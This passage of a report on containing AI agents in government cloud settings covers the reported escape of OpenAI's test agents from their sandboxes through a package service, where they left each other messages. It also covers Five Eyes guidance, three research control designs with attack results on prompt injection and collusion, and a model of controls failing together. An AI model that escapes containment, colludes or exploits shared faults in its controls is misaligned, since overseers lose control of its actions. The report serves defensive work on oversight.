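| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | Released models that the customer has approved |

Accreditation is the least reassuring of these differences. It should mean that an outside reviewer has examined the package service, its credentials and its patches. But the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in the service were unknown even to its vendor, so no reviewer could have found them on a list of known vulnerabilities.

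The safeguards and the tasks matter more. An agent that drafts reports in ordinary office software has little reason to attack a package service, and production settings make an attack even less likely. But more agents mean more chances for an attempt. If, purely for illustration, one session in 1,000 included an attempt on the infrastructure under test conditions, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 100,000. That would be nearly two attempts a week across the 180,000 weekly sessions that a Pentagon official gave for GenAI.mil's agents in April. The true rate for office work is probably far lower, but nobody has published one.

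Some government work also resembles the tests more closely than office work does. A defence agency might use an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network, and would want a model that does not refuse to do so. It would have to reduce some of the safeguards that OpenAI reduced, perhaps while the agent could reach live systems. An evaluation team inside a partition would face the same choice.

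The gap between the models involved in the July intrusion and those available to government users is also narrowing. The research model behind most of the intrusion never went on sale, and the models AWS added to Kiro in GovCloud in June were different. But OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government users in August, and GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part in the intrusion. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to be as capable soon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported in November that the incident had shown isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

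An air-gapped enclave would have stopped the July agents from reaching Hugging Face, because its package service would have had no internet connection for them to use. They could still have used the service to leave each other messages and to reach other systems in the enclave, as they did inside OpenAI.

None of these public accounts describes an agent defeating the separation between two cloud partitions. Kiro's case involved a separate partition, but nobody has explained how Kiro got access to it. OpenAI's agents crossed from sandboxes to the internet, other companies' systems and a research cluster, but OpenAI does not describe any of these as crossings between partitions. AISI's agents had open internet access from the start.

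This absence is mildly reassuring, because the July agents tried a great many routes over several weeks and might have found a similar weakness if crossing between partitions were easy. But they were looking for answers to a test and had little reason to look in a government partition. A crossing in a classified region might never become public, and a provider might mistake one in an ordinary partition for legitimate use. An agent with valid credentials on both sides, like the supply office's agent with access to all 13 systems, could cross without defeating the separation, and no incident database would list this as an escape.

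## Controls that limit an agent inside a partition

An agent with valid credentials can do damage inside a partition without breaching its boundary, so the customer has to add further limits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, gives official advice on how to do so. It is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States).

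### The Five Eyes guidance and government practice

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering simpler remedies first, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

Several invented scenarios explain this caution. In one, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. It gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's own. In another, someone outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does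 both because its permissions allow it.

The same document opens by noting that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". The National Security Agency, one of the guidance's six authors, is part of the US Defense Department. The department had opened GenAI.mil's agents to controlled unclassified information before the guidance appeared, and it announced its agreements for classified networks in the same month. Kiro later received authorisation for similar unclassified information in GovCloud.

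The conflict may be smaller in practice. An authorisation sets the most sensitive information an agent may handle, and many of GenAI.mil's agents may do only low-risk work such as reformatting slides, though the department has not published a breakdown of their work. But summarising controlled information is a sensitive task, however routine the agent's actions are. The guidance is only advice, and an agency can depart from it and accept the risk.

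Some agencies limit which models they use instead. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration says his agency uses only specific models, with continuous monitoring, so that it can trust their output. This makes an agent's behaviour more predictable, but it does not limit what the agent could change if it behaved unexpectedly.

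### Six controls

An agency that gives AI agents sensitive work needs controls that hold even when an agent misbehaves. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that "the model is not a security boundary". Training and instructions make misconduct less likely, but a designer should assume that an outsider has taken full control of the agent. The paper proposes protections for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. It reports no measurements, although most components of the proposed protections are already in use elsewhere.

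| Control | Effect on the three kinds of agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Lets staff trace and stop any of them individually | Registering, reviewing and removing every agent |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Reduce the damage that any of them can do | Tasks fail when the job changes and the permissions do not |
| Egress denied by default | Blocks many thefts through a hijacked agent and hampers one with its own goal; does little about mistakes | Agents lose web search and outside services until someone approves them |
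| Separate administration | Stops a hijacked agent, or one with its own goal, from loosening its limits | More administrators and slower repairs |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Catches many mistakes; catches the other two if the approver can see the real effect | Staff time and delay |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Prevent nothing directly, but help investigators with all three | Storage, people to read them and another collection of sensitive text |

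Giving an agent its own identity makes its actions easier to trace, but when several people share the agent, one of them can use its permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves (the confused deputy problem). Podala Narasimha proposes a token that names both the agent and the person it is working for, so that the service allows only what both are permitted to do. A clerk in the military supply office who may read only one unit's records then couldn't use the agent to read another unit's.

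The token might last 15 minutes and cover five kinds of action. A thief would have little time to use it, but an agent that can renew its token keeps its authority for as long as it runs. Narrow permissions therefore matter more than short-lived ones. Even narrow permissions often limit the kind of action but not its content, so an agent with permission to correct stock figures could set them all to zero. Podala Narasimha adds rules that check each request. One allows an agent to change how many copies of a service are running but not to reduce the number to zero. The supply office could similarly block any correction larger than 5 percent.

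Services should also check permissions each time the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an approval that a system granted at start-up and never rechecked.

Denying egress by default means blocking all outbound connections except those on a list. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can reach its model, the service that looks up network addresses, and a gateway that checks its requests. The tools behind the gateway hold the credentials for making changes, so the agent has no direct route to the control plane. The list must also account for what each permitted service can reach in turn, which was the gap in OpenAI's July tests.

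An office that can't block outbound traffic can still keep the conditions for theft from occurring together. Podala Narasimha recommends requiring human approval for any session that combines text from an outsider, access to something sensitive, and the ability to send data out or change something. For example, an agent that reads suppliers' email could work without access to the stock records.

Separate administration protects the other controls. The people who set an agent's permissions, network rules and logging should use accounts that the agent cannot use, and the agent's own role should not allow it to change these settings. Otherwise, the agent could unblock a connection that the network rules had blocked. This separation causes the most difficulty in an emergency, when the engineer who understands a fault may have to wait for someone else to change a network rule.

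Logs need the same separation. The office can send each entry to a store where the agent can add records but not edit or delete them. A useful log also includes the documents the agent read, so it will contain sensitive text and need protection too.

### Three research designs

Researchers have combined some of these controls into complete systems. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Omega, which mainly addresses who else can access the agents. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor protects from the cloud provider's own software. It runs the model on graphics processors with similar protection.

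Inside this machine, Omega assigns software to three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the most, followed by the software that starts the agents and checks their tool calls and messages against a written policy. The agents and the model have the least, so they cannot rewrite the policy. Omega can also issue a signed report of which model, agent code and other components are running (attestation).

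Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on AMD processors and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors, where it performed about as well as an unprotected deployment. Messages between agents travelled more than ten times faster than when each agent had its own confidential machine. Such machines take about 18 seconds to start, and one server can run only about 500 of them. In a benchmark of attacks on agents' connections to tools, Omega's policies prevented a range of them while the agents continued to work.

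The design relies on the hardware working correctly, and it does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. Many of Lampson's covert channels therefore remain open. Omega could keep a provider's engineer from reading the supply office's prompts, but it would still let the agent delete a storage area if the policy permitted it.

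He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, take away the agent's credentials altogether. The agent can only propose an action, so an outside model can work on a system without having the power to change it. Here, "sovereign" means that the institution keeps the rules, keys, evidence and final execution under its own control. A proposal passes through these steps:

1. Software turns it into a structured contract that names the target, the conditions and a way to undo the action.
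2. The system attaches evidence about the current state of whatever the agent wants to change.
3. It scores the possible consequences, and the score helps determine which checks and human approvals the proposal needs.
4. If the proposal passes, the system signs a certificate for that action, valid for a limited time.
5. A local program called a broker checks the certificate, confirms that nobody has revoked it and that conditions have not changed too much, and carries out the action.

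The last check would help if the agent proposed deleting an unused storage area and a colleague began using it before the deletion. The broker would compare the area's current state with the earlier evidence and could refuse the deletion.

The consequence score is a weighted sum, R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU. B measures how much the action could affect, P any extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard the action is to reverse, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Engineers set the Greek-letter weights by replaying past incidents.

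Two actions can have the same score even if only one of them can be undone. With every weight set to 1 and each factor scored from 0 to 10, permanently deleting one small archive might score 2 + 0 + 3 + 10 + 1 = 16. Restarting a busy service on doubtful evidence might also score 8 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 16, although the office could recover from the restart in minutes. He and Yu therefore let an institution set requirements for a whole class of actions that apply even when an action's score is low. The supply office could require a person to approve every permanent deletion.

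He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 sample actions and 2,500 attempts to get them admitted. They measured practical matters such as delay, whether proposals went to the right checks, and whether someone could reconstruct a decision from the records. The tests show that the process can run, but not how well it withstands a determined attacker or a capable agent.

The logical argument that an agent cannot act on its own holds if the control plane accepts changes only from the broker and the certificate-signing key stays secret. An old administrator credential left on a server would break the first condition. He and Yu acknowledge a remaining risk that a compromised monitoring system could sign false evidence.

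Controls must also cover exchanges between agents from different organisations, such as when a supplier's agent asks the supply office's agent about a delivery. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), each organisation has its own authority that issues identity certificates to its agents. Organisations exchange public keys, so they need no common authority above them. ATI checks the sender's identity and certificate, then checks that the agent about to run has its approved model, tools and instructions. Further rules apply whenever the agent reads or writes data.

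Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack in a simulation, using five AI models, five wordings and three repetitions:

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all its blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Secret replacement of the approved model | 0% | 100% |
| A request to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
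| Collusion to combine private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 kinds | 43% | 84% |

The rise from 20 to 100 percent follows almost directly from the design. Without ATI, the outsider failed only when the model happened to refuse. ATI rejects any request without a valid key before the model sees it. The result confirms that the check works in the simulation, but it is little evidence of how ATI would handle harder attacks.

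Prompt injection gets past these checks because the harmful text can arrive through a genuine agent running approved software. Collusion looks the same as an honest task that needs data from two offices, so ATI flags it in a log for later review. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an earlier entry breaks the chain. The log stores fingerprints of the agent's requests instead of their text. This protects private data, but investigators will need other records to learn what the agent wrote.

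The overall figure of 84 percent depends on the mix of attacks. An office that mainly feared prompt injection would gain almost nothing. The agents ran on small, older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. One of the five models stopped the injection in 93 percent of trials and two never did, so a newer model might produce quite different results. All the simulated organisations ran in one program, and some of the models that judged the outcomes were also under test. ATI's checks took only about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

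### When controls fail together

Combining controls should help, since a harmful action has to get past all of them. If two controls each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 percent of cases. But controls in the same partition often share dependencies. For example, the agent's permissions and the broker that approves its actions may both rely on the partition's identity system, so a flaw there could defeat both.

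Let c be the probability of a shared fault that defeats both controls, and let p and q be the probabilities that each control fails independently when there is no shared fault. The probability that both fail is then c + (1 − c)pq. If p and q are each 1 percent and c is 0.2 percent, the total is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or about 0.21 percent. On average, about 21 of 10,000 harmful attempts would get past both controls, compared with one if there were no shared faults.

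These illustrative figures also show which improvements are worth paying for:

| Arrangement | Probability that every control fails |
|---|---|
| Two controls with no shared fault | 0.010% |
| The same two with a 0.2% shared fault | 0.210% |
| One of them made ten times more reliable | 0.201% |
| A third 1% control added, with the same shared fault | 0.200% |
| The original two, with the shared fault halved to 0.1% | 0.110% |

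Halving the shared fault helps far more than either other improvement. The averages may understate the danger from an agent with its own goal, which could search for the shared fault and then exploit it repeatedly.

OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind, because it linked the sandboxes to each other and to the internet. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a goal that compromising one workload or supporting service should not "by itself" give access to the internet or other internal networks. In the formula's terms, OpenAI was trying to reduce c.

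OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It also put high-risk code behind two network controls, one around each sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report describes further controls, a form of separate administration, that are meant to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

To make these changes, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A government office is unlikely to need monitoring on that scale for an agent that formats reports, but it might for one that administers a network.

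OpenAI went further in October. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline training environments, which OpenAI tested by having its strongest models attack them. The findings included ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. The environment was therefore not secure at first, despite having several barriers, but OpenAI found these gaps through deliberate testing.

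OpenAI has also prepared for a barrier to fail. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company automatically stops training work if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This limits how long a model can do harm, though an agent can delete a database in less time than that.

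The supply office can reduce shared faults on a smaller scale. It could keep a copy of its logs in an account with different administrators, and test whether the network still blocks the agent when the agent has a stolen credential. If it uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions, it should prefer one from another developer. Hidden text that misleads one model may also mislead a closely related one, in which case the reviewer adds little protection.

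### The limits of human approval

The usual objection to human approval is that agencies don't have enough people. Will reports that at a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff and contract support had been cut. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

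Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and to be monitored continuously. He would let them run without human involvement only where the agency had a sound risk management system, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone between those networks and the outside. Most of these conditions match the other controls in the table, so he and Phogat disagree mainly about which actions need human involvement.

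People cannot approve every action an agent takes, just as they cannot read every output that leaves an enclave, but they could review the irreversible actions if those are rare. Suppose 500 agents each take 200 actions a day, and only 200 of the 100,000 actions are irreversible. Spending five minutes on each of those would take about 17 hours, or just over two eight-hour shifts. That is a substantial amount of daily work, but a large agency could probably staff it.

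An office can further reduce the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. If its storage service keeps deleted areas recoverable for 30 days, staff can reverse a mistaken deletion, so they do not need to approve each one beforehand. The agent must not be able to shorten that period. This approach does not work for a confidential email, because the office cannot undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it.

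Selective approval can still miss harm that builds up gradually. He and Yu give the example of an agent that opens a firewall, widens a role's permissions, reverts a service to an earlier version and exports its logs. Each step may look reasonable to the approver, but together the steps expose private data. The approver therefore needs to see what the agent has already done, and the system should limit the total change an agent can make in a day.

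The approver also has to understand the request, which many of Microsoft's digital escorts could not do. In He and Yu's system, each approval is tied to one exact action and the evidence for it, so nobody can reuse it for something else. This does not help an unqualified approver judge the action. If the supply office has nobody who can judge an irreversible action, it can leave that action out of the agent's permissions and ask a qualified administrator to carry it out on the few occasions it is needed.
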